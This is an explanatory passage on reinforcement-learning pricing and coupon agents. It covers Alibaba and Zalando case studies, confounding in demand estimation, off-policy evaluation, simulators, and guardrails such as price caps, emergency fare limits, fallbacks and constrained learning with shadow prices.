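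Alibaba has since worked on the spillover problem. Its newer system, CanniUplift, is designed to avoid issuing coupons that merely move a sale from one seller to another or go to people who would have bought anyway, according to Communicate Online's *New Alibaba AI delivers 4% sales boost without bigger discounts*.

### Learning a coupon sequence on Taobao Live

Liu then trained an agent to choose the coupons. The study's records covered 1,020,898 active users and about 25.9 million coupons over three months of 2019. A coupon such as "¥15 off ¥99" has a discount and a minimum purchase. Liu sorted the discounts and the minimum purchases into five levels each, which gave the agent 25 types of coupon to choose from.

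The reward was the money the customer paid after the discount. The state included about 300 facts about the customer, host, product and video, including the average, smallest and largest discount the customer had received. These discount facts matter most here because they let the agent learn about reference prices. The discount factor was 0.99 per coupon, or about 0.92 a month, since customers received a coupon every 3.6 days on average. This is a much longer horizon than the Tmall agents had.

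Liu used a batch form of Q-learning, the method behind one of the Tmall agents. A batch agent learns only from a fixed set of old records and tries nothing on customers while it learns. This is safer, but if the records hold few examples of a coupon in some situation, the estimate of its value can be far too high, and the agent will then choose the coupon because of that error. Liu therefore ruled out any coupon that was less than 5 per cent as likely as the most common one in the records for that situation.

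The resulting policy gave new customers small discounts and increased them with each visit. A standard prediction model, which counted only the revenue from the current coupon, did the reverse and gave new customers more of the deep discounts. When Liu set the agent to weight future revenue the same as current revenue, its discounts increased even more steeply with each visit.

In January 2020 Liu tested the policy on the same customers for two weeks. Eighty per cent kept getting random coupons, ten per cent got coupons chosen by the agent, and ten per cent got coupons chosen using a structural model. A structural model is a set of equations for how people search, buy and leave, fitted to the records and then used to calculate the best coupons.

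| Revenue gain over random coupons | Estimate from old records | Two-week field test |
|---|---|---|
| Same coupon for everyone | 11% | not tested |
| Best targeting that ignores later visits | 28% | not tested |
| Structural model | 43% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 63% | 60% |

The paper's headline figure of 63 per cent is therefore the estimate from old records. The live result was 60 per cent, which is close enough to make the estimate look trustworthy, at least for a test this similar to the conditions in which the platform collected the data.

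The abstract of Liu's *Dynamic Coupon Targeting Using Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning* puts the advantage of reinforcement learning over the structural model at 20 per cent, while the introduction calls the method 1.5 times as effective. Both figures appear to describe the same offline result. The agent's gain of 63 per cent is 20 percentage points more than the structural model's gain of 43 per cent, and about 1.5 times as large. Neither figure means that the agent brought in 20 or 50 per cent more money than the structural model. In the field test, it brought in 15 per cent more.

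Random coupons are also a weak baseline. Few companies assign discounts at random once they have data, and the offline estimates suggest that ordinary targeting would have captured nearly half of the gain. The field test didn't include ordinary targeting, so the evidence that planning ahead does better than targeting comes only from the offline comparison.

### Do rising discounts teach customers to wait?

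The agent increased discounts fastest for low spenders, which on its face helps them. In the random data, a high-discount coupon brought in ¥3.8 from the average low spender and a low-discount coupon only ¥1.7, so deep discounts led people to buy who otherwise would not have. High spenders brought in more with a low-discount coupon (¥36.4) than with a high-discount one (¥31.1).

But a discount that grows with every visit also gives customers a reason to wait. To check whether they did, Liu compared customers whose discounts happened to rise with others whose discounts stayed level. If customers had been waiting for a better offer, those with rising discounts would have bought less at the start. They bought slightly more, with 4.7 purchases per 100 coupons against 4.3, but the difference could easily be chance.

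This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the platform assigned coupons at random, so customers could not have known that their discounts were about to rise. The comparison shows only that customers don't predict random discounts. Liu accepts that they might learn to behave strategically under a systematic policy, and the two-week trial, with about four coupons per customer, gave them little time to learn.

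Under the agent's policy, viewers could learn that their coupons improve if they enter a few more channels without buying, and improve faster if they spend little. The cart experiment suggests that Alibaba's customers notice such patterns, though their response in the first month was small. The discounts also have a maximum level. Only 1.18 per cent of customers reached it for at least two coupons in a row, too few for Liu to study what they did next.

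The rising schedule probably suits low spenders for the first few weeks. If the platform ran it for a year, some of them would probably also learn to wait for bigger discounts. Liu cites theoretical work on customers who look ahead. According to that work, discounts should still rise where reference prices matter most, but more slowly.

### Daily coupons for 20 million customers

*Personalized Promotions in Practice* (Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov, 2025) describes work with a large American online retailer of home decor that emails each customer a daily coupon for 10, 12, 15, 17 or 20 per cent off an order. The old system put customers into rough groups by spending and time with the retailer. The new one estimates each customer's chance of buying at each discount and picks the discount with the highest expected revenue.

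Suppose 90 out of 100,000 customers of one kind would place a $100 order with a 12 per cent coupon, and 95 would with a 20 per cent coupon. The smaller coupon would bring in $7,920 and the larger $7,600, so these customers get the 12 per cent coupon. If the numbers were 40 and 50, the larger coupon would bring in more, $4,000 compared with $3,520. When the total cost of the discounts exceeds the day's budget, an employee raises a penalty on discounts until the total is within budget.

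The retailer split over 20 million customers at random between the two systems in May and June 2024. Over 11 days, the new system brought in 4.5 per cent more revenue and 5.6 per cent more contribution margin (roughly, profit before fixed costs) than the old one. The gain came from sending discounts to different people rather than spending more on them, because the team matched the old system's promotional budget every day. Revenue from 12 per cent coupons tripled although the system sent only about 12 per cent more of them, presumably because they now went to customers who would have bought anyway.

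This system maximises only the next day's revenue and does not use reinforcement learning. However, it takes past coupons into account, and one of its strongest signals is the best coupon a customer has received in the last seven days. After a good coupon, another large discount has less effect, so the system tends to move the customer to a smaller discount for a while. This works as a mild form of planning ahead and adds very little complexity.

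It also has the cart experiment's weakness. Customers who open the emails, visit their carts and use coupons tend to get the larger discounts. Baek and colleagues see this as a good incentive to engage with the company, but it also gives customers a reason to look interested and not buy.

To study memory more closely, the retailer gave 150,000 customers a random coupon every day for 11 days. People bought less when their best recent coupon had been large, and that coupon predicted purchases better than the average of their recent coupons. The size of the effect is much less certain. Among customers who currently held a small coupon, the purchase rate was 7 per cent higher if their best coupon in the previous three days had also been small. When the comparison covered the previous seven days instead, the rate was 137 per cent higher.

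The larger figure is weak evidence because the seven-day comparison rests on fewer than five purchases. Fewer than one in a thousand customer-days ended in a purchase, only one customer in 128 would get seven small coupons in a row by chance, and seven days of history were available only on the last four days of the test. The three-day comparison has far more data and shows a much smaller effect. For customers holding a large coupon, it shows a drop of about 1 per cent, whereas the theory predicts a rise.

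Baek and colleagues then study how a seller should set discounts if customers do remember the best offer of the last few days. They prove that the best long-run plan can always take the form of a repeating cycle. When the discount shrinks, the seller repeats the new one for as many days as customers remember, and when it grows, the seller offers the new one only once. With a three-day memory, for example, the cycle could be 15, 15, 15, 12, 12, 12 and then 20 per cent. The repeated small discounts give customers time to forget the last large one, so the next large discount comes when it will seem most generous.

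Unlike Liu's rising schedule, which eventually reaches a maximum, a cycle can repeat indefinitely. But the model assumes that customers respond only to past discounts and don't anticipate future ones. A 20 per cent coupon that comes every seventh day is easy to predict, and customers may wait for that day to shop. The retailer has not deployed the cycle, so nobody has tested whether they would.

### Customers who have just paid more

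A price cut also affects people who bought shortly before it, as in Anderson and Simester's 2010 field experiment. A reference price makes customers reluctant to pay the old price again, and recent buyers may also feel the seller overcharged them.

Suppose a customer of the example shop places one $30 order a month, and each order earns the shop $20. If she places 14.8 per cent fewer orders over 28 months, as those customers did, the shop loses about four orders and $83 of profit. A sale at the discounted price of $25 earns $15, so that loss cancels the profit from between five and six discounted sales. The loss from a $5 cut might be much smaller, because the experiment compared deeper discounts with shallower ones at one particular company.

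An agent that changes prices every day creates more of these customers than a manager who holds two sales a year, because each price cut gives the previous day's buyers a reason to complain. As with customers who leave, the agent can learn to avoid this only if its reward includes a penalty for each recent buyer who paid more and its state includes the number of these buyers.

The seller could instead refund the difference to recent buyers. At 40 sales a day, refunding $5 to everyone who bought in the two weeks before the cut would cost the example shop $2,800, nearly all of the $3,000 that the discount earns in its first month.

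## Learning demand from past sales and testing a policy offline

In the examples so far, the shop's demand curve was known. A real seller has to estimate it, usually from past sales. Those records are misleading because whoever set the old prices based them on guesses about demand.

Suppose a shop charges $10 in a normal week and sells 100 units. The manager expects a rush in a holiday week, so she charges $12 and sells 150. If she had charged $12 in the normal week, she would have sold 80. A model fitted to the two recorded weeks estimates that each extra dollar adds 25 sales, when in a normal week it loses 10. An agent using that model will keep raising the price. At $14 the model predicts 200 sales, but the shop would sell about 60 in a normal week.

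The holiday is a confounder, meaning something that affects both the price and the sales. Markdowns are confounded too, because sellers discount products that aren't selling, which makes discounts look less effective than they are. Both errors make customers seem less sensitive to price than they are, which pushes an agent towards prices that are too high.

More records of the same kind don't solve this. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2016) gives the example of a hoodie that costs a campus shop $19 and has always sold at $20 or $28. Two imagined analysts, Alice and Bob, build models that both reproduce the sales records exactly but recommend different prices. Alice assumes that customers were the same on both kinds of day, and finds $20 slightly more profitable ($1.11 a day, against $1.00 at $28). Bob assumes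 that shoppers on the $20 days were more willing to pay $28 than shoppers on the $28 days, so he recommends $28 ($1.36 a day, against $1.07 at $20).

A confounded model can still pick a good price by luck. Using real records of loan offers, Bertsimas and Kallus could show that pricing from predictions alone lost profit in some settings but not in others. Adjusting for the confounding recovered 36 to 70 per cent of the lost profit.

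### Separating the price from the season

The obvious remedy is to compare similar weeks, which is possible only if some weeks don't follow the pattern. Suppose the shop has eight weeks of records.

| Kind of week | Price | Weeks | Units sold each week | Price minus average for that kind | Sales minus average for that kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $10 | 3 | 100 | −$0.50 | +5 |
| Normal | $12 | 1 | 80 | +$1.50 | −15 |
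| Holiday | $10 | 1 | 170 | −$1.50 | +15 |
| Holiday | $12 | 3 | 150 | +$0.50 | −5 |

The true effect of each extra dollar is ten fewer sales, as the last two columns show. But average sales over all eight weeks are still higher at the higher price (132.5 units against 117.5).

Double machine learning does this with hundreds of facts instead of one. One model predicts sales from everything except the price, and another predicts the price from the same facts. The analyst subtracts each prediction from the actual value and relates the leftover sales to the leftover price. In simulations of platform fees, *From Confounding to Learning* (2025) found the estimate unstable and biased without this kind of correction.

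The method assumes that the records include everything that affected both price and demand. If the manager raised the price because a rival had closed, and nobody recorded the closure, the estimate is still wrong. The method also needs some variation in price that the recorded factors don't explain. With only the original two weeks, the holiday predicts the price perfectly, so the method can't separate the effect of the price from the effect of the holiday.

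Randomising past prices removes the first worry, because random prices don't depend on demand. The experiment needn't cover every price: *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (2026) uses double machine learning to turn an experiment with a few price levels into a pricing rule over a continuous range. The seller must then assume that demand changes smoothly between the tested levels.

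Without an experiment, an analyst can look for an instrument, which is something that changes the price but affects sales only through the price. *How does online shopping affect offline price sensitivity?* (2025) uses wholesale costs. A higher wholesale cost gives the shop a reason to raise its price that is unrelated to demand. This fails if suppliers also charge more before holidays, when demand is higher. The correction from using this instrument was statistically significant in some product categories but not in others, so an instrument that works for one product may be of little use for another.

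*Causal Multi-Task Demand Learning* (2026) tries to learn demand without instruments or complete records of the confounders. It combines evidence from many stores or products, including what their price histories indicate about demand.

The fashion retailer Zalando has built double machine learning into a forecaster. Schultz, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Forecasting for Pricing*, use one neural network to predict sales, another to predict the discount, and a third to estimate the price elasticity e. The forecast for a different discount is then

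sales = predicted sales × ((1 − new discount) / (1 − predicted discount))^e

If the networks predict 100 sales at a 20 per cent discount and e is −2, a 40 per cent discount should sell about 178. The team tested a version of this on about 4,500 simulated products whose true demand they knew.

| Average error | Sales at the usual discounts | Sales at other discounts | Effect of price on sales |
|---|---|---|---|
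| Causal forecaster | 10.0 | 12.4 | 25.0 |
| Ordinary neural forecaster | 11.5 | 16.3 | 45.8 |
| Causal forecaster without the discount prediction | 11.0 | 20.5 | 89.1 |

The last row shows that ordinary accuracy tests can be misleading. Leaving out the discount prediction barely changed the error at the usual discounts but more than tripled the error in the estimated effect of price, which is what a pricing agent needs.

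The causal forecaster's advantage was less consistent on real sales. Schultz and colleagues removed past Cyber Weeks, the heavy sales around Black Friday, from the training data and then forecast sales for Cyber Week. The causal forecaster did much better than the ordinary one in 2020 and 2022, and about the same in 2019. When the training data included earlier Cyber Weeks, the ordinary forecaster did better on the same measure in all three years. The causal forecaster is therefore worth the extra work mainly when the agent will charge unusual prices. Schultz and colleagues don't claim to have removed all confounding.

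A seller can also have many sales records but have tried few prices. For example, adding regions that follow the same price list adds records but no new price changes. Cadahia Delgado (2026), in *Across-Design Uncertainty in Short Pricing Panels*, simulated 120 weeks of sales in six regions with ten price changes. Chance differences in the price history accounted for 97.6 per cent of the variance of the error in the estimated elasticity. Standard confidence intervals were far too narrow, and in one comparison they contained the true elasticity only 47 per cent of the time. A correction that compares separately priced units raised that to 93 per cent, provided that the units shared the same true elasticity.

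### Scoring a new policy on old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records made under an old one. Importance weighting does it by counting each record more heavily if the new policy would have chosen that price more often:

estimated reward = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = π(pᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(pᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of records, and rᵢ, pᵢ and xᵢ are the reward, price and situation in record i. The old policy chose that price with probability π₀, and the new one would choose it with probability π.

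Each unit costs the example shop $10. A quarter of visitors buy at $25 and a fifth at $30. The old policy showed a random 80 per cent of visitors the $25 price, and the new one would show 80 per cent the $30 price.

| Price | Visitors on record | Profit | Old share | New share | Weight | Weighted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 800 | $3,000 | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | $750 |
| $30 | 200 | $800 | 20% | 80% | 4 | $3,200 |

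Dividing $3,950 by 1,000 visitors gives the correct value of $3.95 per visitor, compared with $3.80 under the old policy. But the estimate depends heavily on those 200 visitors. If 46 of them had bought instead of 40, which could easily happen by chance, the estimate would have been $4.43. A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is 308 here. The 1,000 records therefore carry about as much information as 308 records made under the new policy.

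The doubly robust estimator adds a demand model. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, start from the model's prediction and use the weighted records to correct its errors:

estimated reward = (1/n) Σ [m(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ(rᵢ − m(xᵢ, pᵢ))]

where m(xᵢ, pᵢ) is the predicted reward at the recorded price and m(xᵢ, π) is the average prediction under the new policy. They prove that the estimate is accurate if either the demand model or the model of the old policy is good. The table shows this for the shop. The bad demand model predicts $4.50 per visitor at $30 instead of $4.00. The bad policy model assumes that the old policy showed $30 to 40 per cent of visitors instead of 20.

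| True value $3.95 | Importance weighting | Demand model alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | $3.95 | $3.95 | $3.95 |
| Demand model wrong | $3.95 | $4.35 | $3.95 |
| Policy model wrong | $2.60 | $3.95 | $3.95 |
| Both wrong | $2.60 | $4.35 | $4.15 |

When prices can take any value, almost no record matches the new policy's price exactly. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts records with nearby prices, as the Tmall offline test did in a cruder way. It also drops the assumption that future customers will resemble past ones, and estimates the policy's revenue in the worst market within a set distance of the records. The seller has to choose that distance, and cannot tell from the old data how far the market will move.

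Sequences of decisions are harder still to evaluate, because the weights for each decision multiply. If an old policy picked one of 13 coupons at random each day, with equal probability, only about one customer in 63 million would have received the seven coupons that a new policy would have chosen for that week.

### Prices that nobody has tried

Neither formula can evaluate a price that the old policy never charged. If $40 is such a price and the new policy offers it to everyone, importance weighting has no matching records to use, and the doubly robust estimate is just the demand model's prediction, with no data to correct it.

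Two demand models can fit the same sales records exactly and still predict very different sales at prices outside those records. If an analyst knows only the example shop's sales at $25 and $30 and assumes constant elasticity, the demand curve through both points has an elasticity of about −1.22.

| Price | True units | True profit | Units on the curve | Profit on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
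| $25 | 50 | $750 | 50 | $750 |
| $30 | 40 | $800 | 40 | $800 |
| $40 | 20 | $600 | 28 | $844 |
| $55 | 0 | $0 | 19 | $857 |

An agent using the curve would charge about $55 and sell nothing.

Maximising profit favours overestimates, so the problem isn't just an unlucky choice of curve. Suppose 20 untried prices would each earn $700, and the estimates miss by about $100 in either direction (a standard deviation of $100). On average, the price with the highest estimate will appear to earn about $887. An agent that learns live would charge that price, get $700 and correct the estimate, but an agent trained only on old records can't make that correction. Q-learning makes this worse because its estimate for today includes the highest estimate for tomorrow, which passes the error back to earlier decisions.

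Zalando's newer pricing system for sales events gives a milder example. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation to compare two forecasters that were about equally accurate on ordinary measures. One was trained to minimise squared error. Prices based on its forecasts were predicted to earn 15 per cent more profit contribution than prices set with perfect knowledge of demand, but they earned 7 per cent less. The other was trained with a different measure of error, and its prices were predicted to earn 6 per cent less and earned 8 per cent less. Both came within 0.1 per cent of perfect knowledge on long-term profit, which the system was maximising, so the first forecaster's fault was mainly that it overestimated profit contribution, which would still have misled a manager who approved it on that basis.

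### Simulators

A simulator lets an agent try any price on artificial customers, but a demand model determines how those customers respond. At an untried price such as $55, their response is still only an estimate. Logged data comes from real customers but covers only past prices.

*Simulation-Based Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalized Retail Promotions* combines the two approaches. Its agents learned from records of random coupons given to 100,000 simulated customers and were then tested in the simulator. Compared with random coupons, two simple bandits and one reinforcement-learning method each earned 26 per cent more revenue, and giving no coupons earned 12 per cent more. A deep Q-network kept the most customers, but its discounts were so deep that it earned 4 per cent less than random coupons. The simulator leaves out stock limits and the wider market, so the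 ranking of methods is more useful than the size of the gains.

Competition is the hardest thing to simulate. The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi built a simulator called RideGym to model apps that list several companies' fares and preselect the cheapest. In *Order Acquisition Under Competitive Pressure*, Shi, Ke and colleagues (2025) explain that testing coupon strategies live could reduce orders and revenue, and argue that agents trained on fixed records don't suit markets where rivals change prices at irregular times. Their agent adjusts to such changes and beat the alternatives in RideGym, but it had also trained there. A seller can check a simulator more fairly by testing whether it reproduces the results of a past price experiment that its builders didn't use.

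### How close offline estimates came at Taobao Deals

Few studies report their offline estimates next to live results. The Taobao Live coupon study did, and its doubly robust estimate was close to the live result. *BCORLE(λ)* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reports a more detailed comparison from Taobao Deals, Alibaba's discount shopping app.

The app gave each user a coupon worth between ¥0.50 and ¥1.10 on the first visit of the day. The agent's reward was 0 if the user came back the next day and −1 otherwise, minus λ times the value of the coupon. A higher λ led the agent to choose smaller coupons. The team trained one agent for many values of λ at once, estimated offline how much each version would spend, and launched the version whose estimate came closest to the budget of ¥4.10 per user per week without exceeding it. An error in the estimate could therefore push actual spending over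 the budget.

Like the Taobao Live agent, this one could choose only coupons that were reasonably common in the records for similar users, so it could not find a good coupon that the old policy had rarely or never offered them.

In a two-week live test in March 2021, users who received the agent's coupons opened the app on 5.83 days in the first week, compared with 5.04 for the company's existing method, at almost the same cost. In the second week the figures were 5.99 and 5.31. The team then compared the offline estimates for the agent with the live results.

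| Error of the offline estimate | Days with a visit | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.22 | ¥0.28 |
| Prediction model alone | 0.14 | ¥0.19 |
| Doubly robust | 0.18 | ¥0.19 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.19 | ¥0.15 |
| The team's own method | 0.04 | ¥0.02 |

Fitted Q-evaluation learns the long-run value of a fixed policy using updates similar to Q-learning's, and the team's method averages several such estimates. An error of 0.22 days is more than a quarter of the first week's gain, but too small to make a good policy look bad. The team wanted to keep the cost within ¥0.10 of the budget, and only their method estimated cost accurately enough for that.

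The doubly robust estimate predicted visits less accurately than the prediction model alone, and in the team's simulator it was sometimes wrong by more than two days. Its guarantee helps only if one of its two models is good. The team's own method did well, but this result comes from one policy on one app, tested right after the period the training data came from. The result is also about visits, so it doesn't show how well anyone can predict profit.

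### What to ask for before a live launch

Even a strong offline result usually justifies only a live test. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, studied minimum prices in advertising auctions. Their best candidate policy raised revenue by 47.7 per cent when they replayed old auctions, and by 43.9 per cent on later auctions they had held back. Five simpler decision rules would have led to a launch. Shekhar and Howard recommended a live trial first, because the replay assumes that advertisers keep bidding as before. They had no live results, so nobody knows whether a launch would have gone badly. Offline tests of a shop's prices carry a similar risk, because customers can also change their behaviour.

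A reviewer should first check the range of prices in the data separately for each product, season and type of customer. *Loss Functions for Discrete Contextual Pricing with Observational Data* (2021) points out that earlier personalised pricing makes some prices common for some customers and rare for others, so the overall range can be wide even when one group was only offered a single price. The report should also give the number of separate price changes, the effective sample size, and the share of the new policy's choices that fall outside the old range. Dropping those choices from the test makes the score less variable, but *DOLCE* (2025) notes that the score then usually describes a different group of cases from the one the seller asked about.

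The estimate also needs a confidence interval, preferably for the difference from the current policy. In the shop example, the estimate of $3.95 per visitor has a 95 per cent interval from about $3.00 to $4.90, which is too wide to confirm a gain of 15 cents. Narrowing it to 5 cents either way would take more than 300,000 visitors. Even across Zalando's 23 live tests, which covered 6.2 million articles, the estimated average gain in profit contribution was 6 per cent, with an interval from 0.8 to 11 per cent.

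Finally, the reviewer should see estimates of customer measures, calculated in the same way as the profit estimate. This takes little extra work, because the weights stay the same and only the reward changes. In the shop example, the new policy earns 4 per cent more profit per visitor, but the share of visitors who buy falls from 24 to 21 per cent, a loss of one buyer in eight. If the records identify customers, the seller can also estimate the share who return within three months. That estimate measures the effect of one new price followed by a return to the old policy, so it will probably understate the effect of charging the new prices permanently.

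## Limiting the agent: price bounds, change caps and constraints

A policy that passes every offline check can still meet situations that were not in its records. Teams therefore also set guardrails, which are fixed limits on what the agent may do. *The Pitfalls of Pricing Algorithms* (Bertini and Koenigsberg, 2021) recommends them to prevent wild surges and to learn how price changes affect the rest of the company. The simplest guardrails are a few lines of code that check each price before customers see it, and they work even if everything the agent has learned about demand is wrong.

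### Floors and ceilings

The first limits to set are the lowest and highest price. The example shop pays $10 a unit, so a floor of $10 stops the agent from selling at a loss. But some losses are worth taking, for instance to clear stock that will soon be worthless. A floor at cost would also have stopped the Tmall agent from selling at a loss for a day in the markdown season, and Liu and colleagues believe that day of losses led to the later gains.

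A ceiling protects the shop when the agent overestimates demand. One demand curve in the previous section fitted the shop's sales at $25 and $30 exactly, yet led to a price of about $55, at which nobody buys. With a ceiling of $35, an agent using that curve would make $750 a day, only $50 less than the best possible profit. But the ceiling reduces profit when demand really is high. If the shop could sell 160 − 2p units on a holiday, the best price would be $45, and the ceiling would reduce that day's profit from $2,450 to $2,250.

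In 2011, two sellers on Amazon were using repricing programs with no price ceiling. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two new copies of a textbook on flies cost more than a million dollars each, and he tracked their prices daily (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, AI Incident Database, 2011). Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. A few hours later, the other program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not have the book and would have had to buy the first seller's copy to fill an order.

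The two factors multiply to 1.268, so each daily round raised both prices by about 27 per cent. On 18 April the higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93, while used copies started at $35.54. The next day the first seller's price fell to $106.23, and the second's then fell to $134.97. Under the same two rules, the higher price would have returned to its peak in about 51 days.

This was a loop between two fixed rules, not reinforcement learning. In Eisen's reconstruction, neither program had a reward or learned from sales. An agent rewarded for profit would at least have recorded that nobody was buying. A $200 ceiling on either program would have stopped both prices from rising, because each depended on the other.

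### Limits on discounts and price changes

A maximum discount stops the agent from cutting prices without limit to win sales. It should apply to the total reduction, because a 20 per cent markdown and a 20 per cent coupon together reduce a $30 product to $19.20, a cut of 36 per cent.

A maximum discount does little to prevent permanent discounting. In the earlier reference-price example, an agent that maximised each month's profit gradually lowered the price to $23.33 and made $711 a day instead of $800. A maximum discount of 20 per cent from $30 would have stopped it at $24, where the shop makes $728. Limiting the number of days a product may be on sale addresses permanent discounting more directly, but it also makes unwanted stock harder to clear.

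A cap on the weekly price change prevents sudden jumps and gives staff time to notice a mistake, but it still allows a large rise over several weeks. With a 5 per cent cap, the price can rise by 80 per cent in twelve weeks (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80). In the example shop, the price would rise from $25 to about $45 and sales would fall from 50 a day to 10. The agent therefore also needs a limit on the total change, such as 10 per cent above a base price that only a person may alter. The cap must also apply to a period of time rather than to each change. If it allows 5 per cent per change and the agent changes the price daily, the price can rise by 41 per cent in a week.

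The cap costs money when the best price has changed. Suppose the shop's supplier doubles the unit cost to $20, so that the best price rises from $30 to $35. Under a 5 per cent weekly cap, the shop reaches $35 in the fourth week and loses about $220 on the way, a little over 2 per cent of its profit in the first three weeks. That is a small price for the protection the cap gives, though a bigger shock would cost more.

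The Tmall agents had to stay within each product's past price range. If the period used to set such a range keeps rolling forward, the agent's own prices eventually determine its bounds. Suppose the software sets the ceiling each day at 10 per cent above the highest price of the last four weeks. An agent that always charges the ceiling will nearly double the price in a week. Without the extra 10 per cent, the range can shrink but never widen. After four weeks between $28 and $30, the agent could not go back to $25 even if demand collapsed. The team can avoid both problems by basing the bounds on costs or on prices from before the launch, and by having a person approve any change to them.

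Limiting how often prices may change protects customers' trust, which is why the Tmall team allowed only one change a day. It also means that fewer customers see a price cut just after they have bought. But the agent reacts more slowly and has fewer price changes to learn from.

### Promotion budgets and emergencies

An agent can stay within every price bound and still give everyone the largest permitted discount. A promotion budget prevents this. A fixed monthly budget may run out early and leave nothing for customers who would have responded well in the last week. Shi and colleagues built a coupon agent for DiDi whose budget is a share of the value of completed rides, so the budget grows with sales.

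Emergencies need tighter limits, because a fare that balances supply and demand on a busy Friday can look like exploitation during a hurricane. Ride-hailing companies have the best-documented rules. In 2014 Uber agreed with New York's attorney general to limit its fares during "abnormal disruptions of the market", as Fox Business reported. Uber's *Partnership with American Red Cross to Support Cities and Citizens During Disasters* then announced a policy for the whole United States. Uber caps prices in each city at the highest price from the previous two months, after excluding the three non-emergency days with the highest prices. If the highest multiples of the normal fare had been 4.1, 3.6, 3.2 and 2.8 on four different days, the cap would be 2.8.

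That is also the cap Uber used in New York during a snowstorm in January 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber, learning from Sandy, caps surge pricing during blizzard*. Digital Trends reported that the cap for the cheaper UberX service was 3.5 in a blizzard a year later. A formula based on past prices lets the cap rise whenever ordinary surges have grown, so it limits how unusual an emergency fare can be without setting a fixed maximum.

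The cap makes rides harder to get because fewer drivers come out. When Virginia declared a state of emergency in February 2015, Uber warned riders in its *Severe Weather Update* (2015) to expect longer waits.

An emergency cap also has no effect until someone switches it on. After the New York subway shooting in April 2022, officials warned people to avoid the area, and fares spiked. Uber then turned off surge pricing there and capped fares across the city, according to Fortune (2022). Planned disruptions are easier because the company can set the cap in advance. Fortune (2016) reported that Uber announced a cap of 3.9 times the base fare before the Washington Metro closed for a day of safety checks.

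Lyft normally capped prices at three times its regular rate, according to The Christian Science Monitor, and Fortune (2015) reported that it lowered the cap to double for the January 2015 storm. A standing cap gives some protection before anyone declares an emergency. A shop could similarly freeze its prices automatically whenever orders jump past a set level, until an employee finds out why.

### A fallback price and a staged launch

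The agent also needs a fallback price for when its data is missing or its output makes no sense. This happens more often than a team might expect. *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a live system that coordinates recommendation models for online shopping, where 5 to 15 per cent of requests revert to the old default settings, depending on the part of the site. Fallback prices used that often would have a real effect on profit, so they should get the same testing as the agent's own prices.

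The last price a person approved is a sensible fallback. It prevents a broken data feed from producing an absurd price, but it goes out of date. In the example with the doubled supplier cost, a shop stuck at $30 would lose $50 a day. *SALE* (2026) builds a fallback price into a pricing algorithm for use when an estimate leaves its valid range. Its theoretical analysis proves that the expected cost of using the fallback shrinks as the estimates improve.

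For discounts, the natural fallback is to offer none. *Next Best Action* (Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coupon planner for the ride-hailing company Lyft that gives no coupon to any type of customer not covered by its plan, which also protects the budget.

A staged launch limits how many products or customers a bad policy can affect. Zalando first tested its new pricing system for sales events in Italy and the Netherlands in October 2023, and a year later ran tests in eleven countries. Birr and colleagues set a "do no harm" standard, under which the new system had to at least match the old one on profit and the value of goods sold. Such a standard needs to specify the largest loss the company would accept, because a test may not rule out a loss. Across all the tests, the estimated change in sales after returns was a gain of 0.6 per cent, but the interval ran from a loss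 of 3.1 per cent to a gain of 4.3 per cent.

Staging delays any benefit for the products in later stages. Short stages also miss slow damage. Zalando's tests lasted between four and ten days, but the agent that lowered its customers' reference price stayed ahead of a fixed $30 price for five months.

### Putting a price on a sales floor

All these limits restrict something the seller controls. The number of sales also depends on customers, so no check on the price can guarantee a minimum. Constrained reinforcement learning deals with goals of this kind by having the agent maximise its reward subject to a condition on another result, such as the number of sales.

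Suppose the example shop wants to sell at least 46 units a day. Without this floor it charges $30, sells 40 units and makes $800. The usual method adds a multiplier, λ, to the reward, so that the agent maximises

(p − 10)(100 − 2p) + λ(100 − 2p − 46)

For a given λ, the best price is 30 − λ/2, and the shop then sells 40 + λ units. The shop needs a λ of 6 to meet the floor, which gives a price of $27, 46 sales and a profit of $782.

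The manager can also use the multiplier to see the cost of raising the floor, which is about $6 of daily profit for each further unit. The multiplier is the same quantity as b in the discussion of objectives, except that the software calculates it from the target.

Economists call such a multiplier a shadow price. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) uses one for limited stock, where it acts as an extra cost of selling a unit now. If the example shop had only 30 units a day to sell, the shadow price would be $10, and the shop would charge $35, as if each unit had cost it $20.

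A real shop doesn't know its demand curve, so the software has to find λ from results. After each period it raises λ if sales fell short of the floor and lowers λ if they exceeded it:

new λ = max(0, λ + step × (46 − units sold))

With a step of 0.5, the shortfall halves each time.

| Period | λ | Price | Units sold a day | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $30.00 | 40 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | $28.50 | 43 | 3 |
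| 3 | 4.5 | $27.75 | 44.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5.25 | $27.38 | 45.25 | 0.75 |
| Eventually | 6 | $27.00 | 46 | 0 |

With a step size of 2.5, λ alternates between 0 and 15 for ever, and the price alternates between $30 and $22.50.

In *A Primal-Dual Online Learning Approach for Dynamic Pricing*, Stradi, Ciampiconi and colleagues (2024) apply the method to a travel site that sells flight tickets and then offers extras such as baggage. Several of them work for the travel company lastminute.com. Their floor is a minimum ratio of ticket sales to website views, meant to prevent overly aggressive prices. After each visitor, the software updates its pricing policy and λ, without assuming demand stays the same.

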